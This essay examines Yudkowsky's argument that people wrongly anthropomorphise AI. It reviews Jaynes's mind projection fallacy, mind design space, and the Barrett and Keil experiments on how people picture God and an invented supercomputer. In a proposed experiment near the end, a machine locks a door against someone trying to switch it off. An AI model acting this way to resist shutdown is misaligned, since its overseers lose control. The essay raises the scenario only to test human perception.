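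The sum is a simplification, since genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. It is good enough for ten genes scattered across the genome.

Yudkowsky applies this to emotion. He writes that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. The draft said that they show these emotions with the same facial expressions, but the printed chapter says only that they all use facial expressions to show them, which leaves more room for cultures to differ. He thinks evolutionary biology both explains and requires this unity. "Requires" seems too strong, because the calculation covers only traits that consist of many interdependent parts. Only evidence about people can show whether disgust is such a trait and how much culture adds to it.

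His claim about what people notice is more convincing. An anthropologist wouldn't think it worth reporting that a newly discovered tribe breathes air and tells stories. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out how much one can safely assume about a complete stranger, including the standard emotions and senses and the ability to speak a language. These assumptions are so safe that they don't feel like assumptions, so people can easily apply them to a machine without noticing.

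### Using one's own mind as a model

People also predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Someone who wants to know how a colleague will take an insult can imagine receiving it and notice their own reaction, without needing a theory of anger. This works because the two minds are alike.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Agent Smith, the supposed artificial intelligence in the film *The Matrix*. Smith is cool and expressionless at first, but when he later describes his disgust with humanity, his face shows the ordinary human expression for it. The film-makers evidently thought of a machine as a person who controls his feelings, so they gave Smith feelings to reveal. Yudkowsky also mentions William Paley, the eighteenth-century theologian who concluded from the complexity of living things that someone had designed them. He cites Barrett and Keil's experiments as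 evidence that people anthropomorphize even against their own stated beliefs.

This account also helps explain overconfidence. A person who knows only that a machine is "intelligent" can still imagine being it, and will always come up with a prediction of what it would do. Nothing in the process reveals that they lack the information to make one. Yudkowsky suggests that this may have contributed to AI's embarrassing history by making it easy for researchers to form false beliefs about what their designs would do.

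Yudkowsky contrasts this with engineering. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only needs to find one bridge that will certainly hold at least 30 tons, and doesn't have to judge whether every possible structure would. Yudkowsky therefore wants researchers to choose a particular AI design about which they can justify a prediction, and he offers no better way to guess what "AIs" in general will do.

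### The mind projection fallacy

The chapter also draws on an idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability describes what somebody knows and that scientists constantly mistake it for a feature of the world. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) named this mistake the mind projection fallacy and compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a strip of film look like real objects moving across a screen.

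The error comes in two forms, according to Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*. People may take something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or they may take their own ignorance for a kind of indecision in nature. He had felt uneasy about such reasoning for some forty years before he realised, in late 1987, that all his examples were the same mistake, and he thought it had taken so long because the mistake had no name. One example was an argument he heard as a physics student: you and I can't tell these particles apart, so the particles behave differently than they would if we could. Jaynes thought this credited human knowledge with power over matter. (Most physicists would answer that the particles really are identical and that this has measurable effects. Jaynes's view of quantum theory is a minority one, but the fallacy doesn't depend on it.)

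*Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's book on probability, notes that his usual target was the belief that a coin's probability of landing heads belongs to the coin. Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is in the Mind* explains the point with a coin that someone has told you is biased, without saying which way or by how much. Someone who thinks of probability as a long-run frequency will say that the probability of heads can be anything except 0.5, because a biased coin certainly doesn't land heads half the time. Jaynes's side says it is 0.5, because you have no more reason to expect heads than tails.

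Some numbers make this clearer. Suppose you know that the coin lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and have no reason to favour one over the other. Then the probability of heads on the first toss is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5.

Now the coin lands heads. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it is the kind that favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of heads on the next toss becomes

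0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The probability changed because your information did, even though the coin is the same. Yudkowsky adds a robot that watches a coin-flipping machine closely enough to predict each result with 90% accuracy. The robot and a human bystander give different probabilities for the same toss, and neither is wrong about the coin.

Jaynes didn't deny that the world contains frequencies, which people can measure. But people assign a probability based on what they know, so the 0.5 is a mistake only if someone offers it as a measurement.

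Jaynes connected the fallacy to anthropomorphism. His oldest example of the first form is the invention of gods. People who were aware of their own will but knew nothing of physical law asked who was causing the weather, when they should have asked what was causing it. Yudkowsky's footnote on Jaynes instead uses an example of the second form. Calling a phenomenon mysterious suggests that mysteriousness is a property of the phenomenon, when it is a fact about the person who doesn't understand it.

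### The alien and the torn dress

Pulp science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed an alien "bug-eyed monster" carrying off an attractive woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a completely separate evolutionary history would have no reason to desire women. Yudkowsky doubts that the artist reasoned that all minds are much alike and so the insect must share his tastes. (The draft says that people don't make such mistakes by explicit reasoning, which the printed chapter softens to say that they usually don't.) He thinks the artist probably never considered the alien's point of view. A woman in a torn dress looked sexy to the artist, who treated this as a fact about her, like her height.

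In a later essay Yudkowsky put this in programming terms. Attractiveness is a function of two things:

Attractiveness(admirer, person admired).

The artist used it as a function of one:

Attractiveness(person admired).

With the admirer left out, it makes no difference whether he is a man or a beetle.

Strictly speaking, this stretches Jaynes's idea. The chapter's footnote defines the fallacy as confusing states of knowledge with properties of objects, and finding someone attractive isn't a state of knowledge. But in both mistakes, a person attributes something to an object that depends partly on the observer.

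Yudkowsky uses the magazine cover to illustrate anthropomorphism, which he has just explained as putting oneself in another's place. Yet by his account the artist did not imagine being the alien and gave no thought to its mind. The next paragraph of the printed chapter says that if "self-brain query" produced the image, then anthropomorphism caused the belief. This does not address the difference between modelling another mind on one's own and failing to consider another mind at all.

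Both mistakes appear in the beliefs about AI that Yudkowsky attacks. People who expect an AI to resent unpaid work are imagining how they would feel in its position. Asking whether an AI might come to find curiosity more interesting than helping people looks more like the artist's mistake, because it treats "interesting" as a property of the activity without explaining what would make the activity interesting to this AI.

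They call for different remedies. Asking the artist "attractive to whom?" may be enough, because he will probably then see that a giant insect need not share his taste. The question does little for people who are already imagining themselves as the AI, because they will answer it from a human point of view. They need facts about how the system works, or a method of prediction that doesn't rely on empathy.

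Jaynes admired scientists who invented hypotheses from their own imaginations, as long as they were ready to test and reject a hundred of them to find the right one. On this view, it is fine to ask what one would do in a machine's place, provided one treats the answer as a guess and checks it. That is sensible advice about a chess program, but in 2006 nobody could check such guesses about superhuman AI.

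### The fallacy at one remove

Correcting the first mistake can lead to the second. In the August 2006 draft, which the institute also hosts in a Chinese translation, *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* (Yudkowsky, 2006), somebody asks the artist whether a giant male bug would be more likely to desire giant female bugs. The artist replies that even if the alien starts out liking hard exoskeletons, it will soon realise that women have much nicer, softer skins. The artist adds that aliens with advanced enough technology will re-engineer themselves to prefer soft skins.

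Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The artist now says that the alien would reason its way to human tastes, rather than be born with them. But an alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want to like anything else, unless evolution has somehow given it a human sense of which tastes are sexy to have. The artist is still attributing his own preference to the alien, but it is harder to spot in the alien's judgment about what to desire than in its desires.

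The printed chapter omits this exchange but answers a common objection to Friendly AI in much the same way. People often told Yudkowsky that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and so would break any constraint. He replies that being able to change its goals doesn't give the AI a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he doesn't now want people to die.

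His later post *Humans in Funny Suits* parodies the same sort of reasoning. He pretends to argue that an intelligent alien must have an upright torso and two legs with one knee each, because any intelligence needs hands, and so on. In fact, aliens on screen have knees because human actors play them.

Yudkowsky's warning about long arguments is reasonable. If each step in a ten-step argument has a 5% chance of containing a hidden human assumption, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. But the artist's argument is bad because it assumes human tastes, not because it is long. One can test each step by asking whether it would hold for a creature with quite different tastes. "Soft skins are nicer" fails this test. "A creature with more resources can get more of what it wants" holds for many creatures, including ones that like exoskeletons.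 Someone who used only steps like the second could conclude that an alien will behave as people do, and would not be committing this fallacy.

### The map of possible minds

Everything so far explains why people would expect AIs to be like humans, but it doesn't show that AIs will be different. To argue that they will be, Yudkowsky points to the range of minds that could exist.

Yudkowsky begins with how much living things have in common. Once other genes depend on an early gene, it can hardly change without breaking them. For example, a mutation in one of the genes that lay out an embryo's body plan can produce a fruit fly embryo that is normal except for having no head. Many of these genes are the same in flies and humans. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use for energy, has barely changed in two billion years. A person therefore shares much machinery with a petunia, whereas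 two AI designs need not share any.

He then asks the reader to imagine a map of mind design space, the set of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle that holds all biological life. The rest of the map holds all other possible minds. The map lies within a larger space of optimization processes, Yudkowsky's term for any system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is in that larger space but not on the map, because it produces eyes and wings without having a mind.

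He uses the term "optimization process" to avoid asking what an AI "wants", and asks instead which outcomes the process tends to bring about. He grants that separating capability from motive, as he often does himself, is an anthropomorphic way of dividing up the subject, though a useful one. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, and he can't predict a single turn but is confident about where they will end up. The example is a little too easy, because the friend is human and has said where they are going, whereas with an unfamiliar AI the outcome is what one would most like to know.

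Yudkowsky concludes that the space of possible minds is so large that it "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". He is right about one kind of reasoning, which infers what an AI will do from a claim about all minds. Someone might argue, for example, that an AI will love its children because all minds love their children, but a single possible mind that doesn't is enough to refute that claim. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* says that the space contains a mind with almost any logically consistent property one can imagine. The chapter rightly uses the same point against people who say that no AI could ever be Friendly.

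We can't infer which minds engineers will build from the number of possible minds. The probability that the first powerful AI is humanlike is the sum, over all humanlike designs, of the chance that someone builds each one first. The number of other designs doesn't appear in that sum. If engineers picked a design at random from a billion, of which one was humanlike, the chance would be one in a billion. If they were instead trying to copy a human brain and had an even chance of success, it would be one in two, however many other designs were possible.

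Yudkowsky points out in the chapter that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would make a working car, so assembling one at random would take many times the age of the universe. Toyota can make Corollas because its designers are trying to make cars.

Yudkowsky could reply that this is his point, since nobody will hit the small human corner of the map without aiming for it. That is a fair argument against people who expect human motives to appear without anyone trying, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on what engineers do. AI designers are human, build systems to do human work, and reuse one another's methods and code, so their designs are likely to be much more alike than two points chosen at random. Old software that newer programs depend on is also hard to change, for the same reason that the genes for a fly's head are. None of this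 makes an AI humanlike, but it means that one has to look at how people are building it. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky likewise concludes from the map that one should discuss what a particular mind does as a result of its own makeup.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Anthropomorphism also distorts people's sense of how intelligent an AI could be. The word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein rather than humans in general. Psychologists measure differences between individuals with *g*, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Yudkowsky compares this to measuring height differences of a few millimetres within a species of giants. Every human, but no mouse, has the general ability to handle a huge variety of problems. People overlook this ability because, as he explained at the start, everyone they meet has it.

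He argues that the entire range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. People who think of superintelligence as an extreme version of Einstein imagine a machine that is very good at chess and mathematics, and they may feel sure that it would be no match for a gun, even though human intelligence produced guns. Picturing a brilliant politician such as Bismarck instead doesn't help, since Bismarck is inside the dot too.

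In a later section of the draft, on how fast an AI might improve, Yudkowsky argues that judging an AI on a human scale can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. He imagines an AI improving at a steady rate, passing the mouse and then the chimpanzee. Observers keep calling it stupid because it can't hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. Then, in perhaps a month, it crosses the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein, and to them it seems to have jumped from stupidity to genius. He doesn't expect events to go exactly like this, because he doubts that an AI able to improve itself would advance steadily.

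Nobody has a unit for measuring the distance from an amoeba to a human, so nobody can check how small the dot representing the human range should be. Yudkowsky's best evidence that it is small is how much humans can do that chimpanzees can't, with a brain only about three times as large. Progress in a single skill can still be slow within the human range. Mac Hack was playing in human chess tournaments in 1967, at the level of a weak club player, and Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until thirty years later. Chess is one narrow skill, and Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence, but the example shows that the human range isn't small on every scale that matters.

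This mistake also differs from expecting an AI to want revenge. People who make it may have no false beliefs about an AI's motives. They use the differences among humans as a scale and misjudge how much that scale covers.

### Evolutionary biology as practice

Yudkowsky recommends that anyone who wants to become less anthropomorphic study evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics. Early biologists, he writes, tried to predict natural selection by asking what they would do in its place. They expected it to produce pleasant results and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. Biologists began to systematically remove this reasoning from their field only in the late 1960s, after work such as George Williams's 1966 book.

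Unlike speculation about AI, this history offers anthropomorphic predictions that people could check. A student can follow a plausible story about what selection ought to favour, then do the algebra and find that the gene would die out. The calculation about ten genes is a small exercise of this kind. Its result, 1 in 1,024, shows why evolution can't assemble a useful trait all at once simply because it would be useful.

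The practice seems best suited to people who use themselves as a model, because it gives them a method that doesn't require them to imagine being anything. The chapter cites no experiment on whether it would carry over to AI. Explicit warnings do almost nothing against hindsight bias, so a course in biology may not work against anthropomorphism either. Natural selection also doesn't foresee or plan, but an advanced AI might, so a student who had learned to distrust all talk of plans could fall into mechanomorphism and underestimate the AI.

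### Debunking a belief and refuting it

Yudkowsky writes that if the artist's own human reactions produced his image of the alien, then anthropomorphism caused his belief, and no amount of rationalisation will change that. This is true as a statement about causes, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is correct.

Suppose that people would find it obvious that an AI will want freedom whether or not it really would. Then the fact that they find it obvious is no evidence either way. In Bayesian terms,

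odds after hearing the intuition = odds before × P(intuition | true) / P(intuition | false).

If the two probabilities on the right are equal, their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who had put the chance at 20% on other grounds should leave it at 20%. Showing that an intuition has a biased source removes the support it seemed to give the belief. Going below 20% would require a reason to think that such intuitions are wrong more often than chance, or a direct argument that the AI won't want freedom.

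Much the same is true of rationalisation. A person who starts from a conclusion and looks for arguments to support it will tend to report only the ones that do, so their finding one is weak evidence for the conclusion. The argument may still be sound, though, and once it is written down, other people can check it whatever the author's motive. Juries, for example, are right to listen to the evidence a barrister presents, even though the barrister is paid to argue for one side.

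The draft explains what is wrong with the artist's claim that the alien would re-engineer itself, and the explanation would hold even if he had arrived at his view honestly. The printed chapter omits that exchange but keeps the passage about rationalisation, so a reader of the book learns where the artist's belief came from but sees less of why his best defence of it fails.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky mentions early AI researchers who believed that a layered artificial neural network would be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, a method that repeatedly adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. He thought this was wishful thinking, closer to alchemy than to engineering. He may well have been right that those researchers couldn't explain why it should work, and the networks of their day were very limited. But their belief has held up better than their reasons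 for it, because today's leading AI systems are much larger neural networks that developers train by backpropagation.

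## The God-concept experiments offered as evidence

Yudkowsky relies on a single set of experiments, most of them about God, as evidence that people anthropomorphise unconsciously, and even against their stated beliefs. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) studied how people think about a being that their religion describes as completely unlike them. Christian, Jewish and Muslim teachings describe God as not limited by space, but believers also say God watches, listens and answers. They may mean this as metaphor, or it may be how they really picture God.

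Asking people directly how they picture God wouldn't settle the matter, because those who picture him as something like a very powerful man may be embarrassed to say so and give the official doctrine instead. Barrett and Keil called this problem "theological correctness". To get around it, they told people short stories about God and looked at what they misremembered.

### The drowning boy

In one story, a boy swimming alone in a fast river traps his leg between two rocks. He thinks he is going to drown, so he struggles and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world when the boy starts praying, but soon pushes one of the rocks aside, and the boy gets out.

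The story leaves open whether God finished with the other prayer first. People who think God can attend to everything at once have no reason to suppose so, but those who picture God doing one thing at a time may well remember it as part of the story.

Barrett and Keil recorded eight stories like this, each about 100 words long. After each story, students guessed the age and sex of its author, which gave them time to forget the exact wording. They then heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to mark whether the story had included each one. Of the 66 statements, 44 were "base" items about the plain facts, such as "The boy was swimming alone," and their right answers were split almost evenly between yes and no. The other 22 were "God" items, such as "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy." Every God item added a humanlike detail that the story had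 left out, so the right answer was always no.

Eighteen students did the story task and also filled in a questionnaire about God. They came from several religions, and some were atheists or agnostics, whom the experimenters asked to answer as if God existed. All but one agreed that God knows everything, can read minds and can do several mental tasks at once. Nobody who answered the question about location thought that God is in one place at a time. In the story task, they were right on 86.2% of the base items but only 38.8% of the God items. So on about 61% of the God items, they wrongly reported that a story had contained a humanlike detail.

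A student with a poor memory would do badly on both kinds of item. To compare groups fairly, Barrett and Keil therefore calculated

adjusted accuracy = accuracy on God items / accuracy on base items.

They did this for each person and averaged the results, which gave 45.1% for God.

The right answer to a God item was always no, so a habit of saying yes when unsure would also lower the score, but this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose students remember a share *m* of the base items and guess the rest, getting half of those right. Then *m* + ½(1 − *m*) = 0.862, so *m* is about 0.72. If they remembered the God items equally well, they would still score about 72% even if they said yes to every one they had forgotten.

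The God items may have been harder, since some differ from the story by only a word or two. In one story, God is "aware" of a girl's kindness to a baby bird and is pleased by it, while in the God item, God is pleased by "seeing" it. In another item, God "heard" a woman's prayer, while in the story God responded to it. Believers often talk about God hearing prayers, so agreeing with this item is weak evidence that someone imagines God hearing as a human does.

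Barrett and Keil reply that the two kinds of item must differ in more than difficulty, because students who did well on the base items did hardly any better than others on the God items (the correlation was 0.09). This argument is reasonable but not decisive. They got better evidence by giving people the same items with other characters in place of God.

### Uncomp

One of those characters was Uncomp, a super-computer that the United Nations has built by the year 4093 to keep the peace and do good. Barrett and Keil read a description of it to 15 other students. Uncomp consists of pairs of microscopic disks, one for sensing and one for acting, which cover every square centimetre of the earth. The disks never move, but with them Uncomp can read minds, move objects without touching them and influence what people feel. It has no central processor, so it isn't anywhere in particular, and it can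 do many things in many places at once. It also has one program for ethics and another for emotions.

The students heard the description twice and took a seven-question quiz on it. Only one student made a mistake, on one question, and the experimenter corrected it. They then heard the same stories with small changes. People called Uncomp instead of praying to God, and a crossword-solving angel became a UN delegate. The experimenters left out two items about location, because the description had already answered them.

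The students got 81.5% of the base items right and 49.1% of the Uncomp items. Their adjusted accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 45.1% for the God group. They did better than that group on 15 of the 20 items and worse on four, and the difference was statistically significant despite the small groups.

This experiment tested whether the wording of the stories was enough to explain the mistakes about God. If it were, people should have made just as many mistakes about Uncomp. They made fewer, so Barrett and Keil concluded that the stories couldn't fully explain people's humanlike picture of God.

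The students still made many mistakes, which matters more to anyone interested in AI. Some remembered Uncomp moving, although they had just correctly answered that it can't. Barrett and Keil think the most likely reason is that Uncomp was too new and complicated to keep in mind, so students fell back on an easier, humanlike picture. They also suggest that the students' idea of Uncomp may have changed as they listened, or that people found such powers hard to accept in a physical machine.

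But a score of 49.1% is almost exactly what guessing would produce. Fifteen students answered 20 items each and got about 147 of the 300 right, where coin tosses would average 150. The God group did reliably worse than chance, which means something was biasing them towards yes. With Uncomp, some students may have been picturing a person while others answered correctly, or they may all have been unsure and guessed. Either could produce the same average. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the score, since the calculation above gives a minimum of 63% for students who got 81.5% of the base items right. So the Uncomp items were hard in some way that the base items weren't, though this may have been partly due to their subtle wording.

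The scoring also counted some reasonable inferences as mistakes. Uncomp has sensors that work roughly like sight and hearing, and a program for emotions. A student who agreed that Uncomp was pleased by *seeing* the girl help the bird was wrong about what the story had said, but the inference fits Uncomp's description and doesn't show a tendency to ignore what makes Uncomp different from a human.

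### Reminders, warnings and lists

Before hearing the stories, another 15 students spent ten minutes answering questions about God, such as whether God could prevent a flood, work on a crossword puzzle and listen to a thousand people's prayers at the same time. They scored 47.3% on the God items, compared with 38.8% for students who hadn't answered these questions first. Westh calculates an adjusted figure of 54.9%.

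The students' scores varied a lot. One, who explained that God isn't limited to our five senses, then got 90.9% of the God items right. Another, who didn't seem to take the questions seriously, got 27.3%. The improvement suggests that at least some people have a less humanlike idea of God and use it more when reminded of it.

Barrett and Keil then gave printed stories to 81 new students, who could take as long as they liked and look back at the text. This made it possible to rule out bad memory as the explanation. There were five groups:

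| Character in the stories | What readers had besides the stories | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | Nothing | 46.1% |
| God | An instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | Nothing | 62.2% |
| God | A questionnaire on specific nonhuman properties, which they filled in first | 76.6% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | A written description of the same properties | 92.5% |

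The Superman score is a useful benchmark because readers who picture Superman as humanlike are right. He moves from place to place and presumably can't listen to everything at once. Readers still lose marks for assuming these details, because the stories don't state them. In this version of the task, they score in the forties even for a character everyone agrees is much like a person.

God's score was somewhat higher, but not significantly so. Telling readers that God is radically different from a human didn't help. They averaged six points lower than readers who got no instruction. With only 16 people in each group, this doesn't prove the instruction was useless. A rough 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 22 points worse to 10 points better, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

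Mog, Beebo and Swek were invented beings from another dimension. Students could consult a description of them at any time. It stated, for example, that Mog has no location, that nothing can stop Mog from sensing something, and that Mog can attend to any number of things at once. Students got 85.6% of the relevant items right, against 92.6% of the base items, a difference of about one and a half items out of 22. So the items weren't too subtle for students to answer.

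Readers who filled in the questionnaire about God agreed, on average, with 80% of the same properties. Although they too could look back at their answers, they did significantly worse than the readers who had the description of Mog and the other invented beings. Barrett and Keil take this as strong evidence that people already have a humanlike idea of God, which interferes, while they have no earlier idea of an invented being to displace.

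Finally, they asked 13 people to rewrite four of the stories in their own words. No one asked them leading questions, but 26 of the 52 retellings added something humanlike, and only two added anything to clarify God's nonhuman powers. In one story, God is listening to two birds when a jet lands so loudly that the birds can't hear each other. Several people wrote that God couldn't hear the birds either. One person turned God into a homeless man in one retelling and the president of a corporation in another.

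### What Yudkowsky took from the paper

In the August 2006 draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky describes the experiments on God and then the Uncomp group, which he calls lucky for his purposes. He says these students also anthropomorphised strongly, though significantly less than the God group. He considers the key result to be that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still imagine it as humanlike.

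This is close to what Barrett and Keil concluded, and Yudkowsky was open about the effect being weaker for a computer. But a score at the level of guessing can't support the word "strongly." The students had also accepted a piece of science fiction a few minutes earlier and passed a quiz on it, rather than holding any belief about real AI.

The draft mentions the people who retold the stories in their own words, but not Mog, Beebo and Swek or the other four groups that answered questions about printed stories. This omission is serious because Yudkowsky goes on to call the bias insidious, partly for operating "in the face of apparent knowledge". The experiments on God and Uncomp fit that description, but readers who had the relevant knowledge written in front of them made hardly any mistakes. Someone who knew the research only from the draft would think anthropomorphism much harder to correct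 than the full results suggest.

The omission also left out some of Yudkowsky's best evidence. In 2001 he had written that nearly everyone agrees in the abstract that AIs will be alien, but that each particular difference still comes as a shock. The readers who had to think of God as radically different from a human behaved just as he described. They accepted the difference as a general statement but seem to have hardly applied it to the story they were reading.

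Barrett and Keil said their results could fit Guthrie's view that people see anything new or ambiguous as human until they have evidence against it. But they said its basic premise, a general bias towards anthropomorphism, still needed empirical support. They also considered Caporael's idea that people anthropomorphize only agents they understand poorly, which fits the results for Mog, Beebo and Swek somewhat better.

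### Did the stories cause the mistakes?

Barrett developed the findings into a broader theory in his 1999 article "Theological Correctness". He argued that people have several ideas of the same god, some simple and some complicated, and use the simple ones when they need to draw quick conclusions. Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part I* compares this to a teacher who sincerely says that pupils of all races are equally well behaved, yet suspects pupils of colour as soon as something goes missing. Other researchers took up the theory, and Boyer wrote that the story task creates "cognitive pressure" that pushes people back to a humanlike god.

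Westh doubts there was any such pressure. Giving people unlimited time with the printed stories didn't significantly improve their answers about God. It also isn't obvious why stories should be harder to process than theology, since four-year-olds can tell stories and hardly anyone discusses omnipresence without some education. The second point seems stronger to me.

 

Average accuracy for God rose from 45.1% with recorded stories to 62.2% with printed ones, and a real improvement could easily go undetected in groups this small.

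Westh thinks the wording of the stories produced the results. The story of the drowning boy says that "though" God was answering another prayer, God responded to the boy "before long". "Though" makes sense only if answering one prayer would normally get in the way of answering another, and "before long" implies that the boy had to wait. Readers who conclude that God finished answering the first prayer before helping the boy have understood the English correctly. One of the people who rewrote the stories commented that this one "suggests" God can't listen to more than one prayer at a time, and compared God to Santa Claus delivering toys to every house in one night. That comment reads like an interpretation of the story and needn't reflect the person's own idea of God.

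On this account, people weigh the cues in a story against any other information they have. The description of Mog, Beebo and Swek was a strong cue in the other direction, so it outweighed the cues in the story. The description of Uncomp and the questions about God were weaker cues, which may be why their adjusted scores were similar, at about 60% and 55%. Westh proposed testing this directly by rerunning the experiment without the suggestive wording. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published that test or any other direct replication of the 1996 experiments.

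If Westh is right, people would be most likely to misjudge an AI when they read or hear a story about one. This would still matter a good deal, because much of what people know about advanced AI comes from films, novels and imagined scenarios. It would also give Yudkowsky a better reason for some of his odder word choices, such as refusing to call an AI "he" or "she" and writing about "optimization processes" rather than what an AI wants.

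### Tests without stories

Later experiments found a conflict between intuition and doctrine even without stories. In *The Embodied God* (2019), Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues asked Christians to judge statements about God as true or false according to their theology, as quickly and accurately as they could. Some statements, such as "God has beliefs that are true," fit both doctrine and what one would expect of a person. Others, such as "All beliefs God has are true," are correct doctrine but would be false of any human. There were also statements about God's body and location, such as whether God can occupy the space inside a boulder.

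In the main experiment, 127 people recruited online judged statements about God more slowly and less accurately when doctrine and intuition conflicted. The researchers then repeated the test with 19 students in Hawaii, after preregistering their predictions. Conflict reduced accuracy from 96.5% to 87.9% for statements about God's mind, and from 94.9% to 90.0% for statements about God's body and location. A further experiment found similar effects for Jesus and the Holy Spirit. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced "God" with "my priest" in most of the statements, so awkward sentences can't explain it.

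This counts against the idea that people picture God as humanlike only because a story leads them to. But the effect is much smaller than in the story experiments. Christians who thought about doctrine directly still answered correctly about nine times in ten, even on the difficult statements. The two methods measure different things, so their scores can't be compared directly, but it seems likely that stories make the problem much worse.

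The intuition also seems to last. The Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* describes the same group's earlier study of Christians aged 18 to 87. They were 7% less accurate when doctrine and intuition conflicted, and the gap was no smaller among older people who had believed all their lives. Three participants had master's degrees in theology and had taught religion. All three were slower on the conflicting statements, and two were less accurate.

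It is less clear that people start out with a humanlike God and only later learn otherwise. Barlev and colleagues cite research in which children under five who thought their mother's knowledge was limited thought the same of God. Barrett and Richert (2003), in *Anthropomorphism or preparedness*, had suggested that research on children might support an alternative to the traditional view that children first think of God as a big superhuman in the sky.

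### Other religions

Most experiments on religious thought have used Western participants and Judeo-Christian ideas of God, as Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) point out. Barrett had tested early on whether the results held elsewhere. In *Cognitive constraints on the Hindu concepts of the divine* (1998), he gave Hindus in northern India a questionnaire about Brahman, Shiva, Vishnu or Krishna, and a story task. Their answers again differed strikingly between the two tasks.

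Chilcott (2016), in *Relations between Gauḍīya Vaiṣṇava Devotional Practices and Implicit and Explicit Anthropomorphic Reasoning*, reports a story task with 184 Krishna devotees in West Bengal, whose religious practices aim at a personal relationship with the god. The researchers expected those who practised more to picture Krishna as more humanlike. Instead, those devotees pictured him as less humanlike, though the effect was small and education and age were better predictors. The researchers attribute this to the tradition teaching newcomers about Krishna's nonhuman side, which gives them another basis for reasoning about him.

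This is consistent with the finding that intuition still influences lifelong Christians. People can keep an intuition and still learn to rely on it less, and what they learn probably matters more than how long they have believed.

### From attention to motives

Yudkowsky's diagnosis is mainly about motives, such as resentment and selfishness. Barrett and Keil instead tested whether people think of God as moving, being in a particular place, needing senses, having limits on what those senses can pick up, or doing one thing at a time. They included no items on whether God loved, hated or wanted power.

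They could hardly have scored such an item anyway, because the religions in question teach that God loves people, so somebody who imagines a loving God isn't contradicting doctrine. The stories say that God was pleased, enjoyed a smell and comforted a frightened woman. Westh points out that the experiment didn't count any of this as anthropomorphism, although enjoying something is much more distinctively human than being in one place, which is also true of a boulder. Some of the mistakes may therefore come from treating God as a physical object, without any assumption about human minds.

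Uncomp is also a poor test of motives. The United Nations built it to do good, and it has programs for ethics and emotions, so students who thought it felt sorry for the drowning boy would have been following the description. The experiment can't show whether people would attribute human feelings to an AI that had none.

The mistakes students did make also differ from the ones that worried Yudkowsky in 2001. Someone who forgets that Uncomp can do many things at once will underestimate it, which supports his separate argument that people judge an AI's abilities on a human scale. But this gives no particular reason to think that people will expect an AI to want revenge.

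One can still argue indirectly that if students lose track of a fact as simple as "Uncomp does not move" within minutes, they may find it at least as hard to remember that an AI has no sense of pride. There is also some evidence that people who make God humanlike in one way do so in others. In *Theories of God*, Shtulman and Rattner (2018) asked 275 students which of twelve human properties God has. On average, the students accepted 2.4 of the four psychological properties, but only 0.9 of the four physical ones and 0.6 of the four biological ones. Students who accepted more physical properties also tended to accept more psychological ones, with a correlation of 0.62. However, the psychological properties were dreaming, seeing, talking and thinking, so even this study provides little evidence about motives.

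Results about God may not carry over to machines. In *Cognitive Biases and Religious Belief*, Willard, Cingl and Norenzayan surveyed 2,022 people in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. People with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise were more likely to believe in the paranormal, but no more likely to believe in God. The study measured whether people believe in God, not how they picture God, so it is only weak evidence that religious ideas are a poor guide to how people treat other nonhuman things.

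A proper test of Yudkowsky's claim would be fairly easy to design. Readers could learn about a machine that has no wish to survive and no feelings about how people treat it. They would then read a story in which someone insults the machine and tries to switch it off, and the machine locks the door because it has a delivery to finish. Afterwards, the experimenter would ask whether the story said that the machine was angry or afraid. A second group could read the same story about a person, to show how often readers infer those emotions when it is reasonable to do so.

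### What helps

The 1996 experiments are more useful as evidence about correcting the bias than about motives. A general warning that God is radically different from a human had no detectable effect, much as telling people to avoid hindsight bias was found to do almost nothing. A list of specific differences worked very well, at least when readers could keep it beside them.

By this standard, some of Yudkowsky's arguments are likely to work better than others. The map of possible minds, with humans in a tiny corner, shows readers that an AI could be very different from them but doesn't show how, much like the instruction that failed. The 2001 text goes through retaliation, selfishness, pain and other traits one at a time and explains what an AI would do instead, which is closer to the description of Mog, Beebo and Swek.

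But Barrett and Keil invented Mog, so their description of it had to be true, while a list of an AI's properties can be wrong. Someone who memorized the 2001 list would make good predictions about the kind of AI Yudkowsky wanted to build, but might make bad ones about an AI built differently. The description of Mog also covered exactly the properties the questions were about, whereas nobody knows in advance which properties of a superhuman AI will matter.

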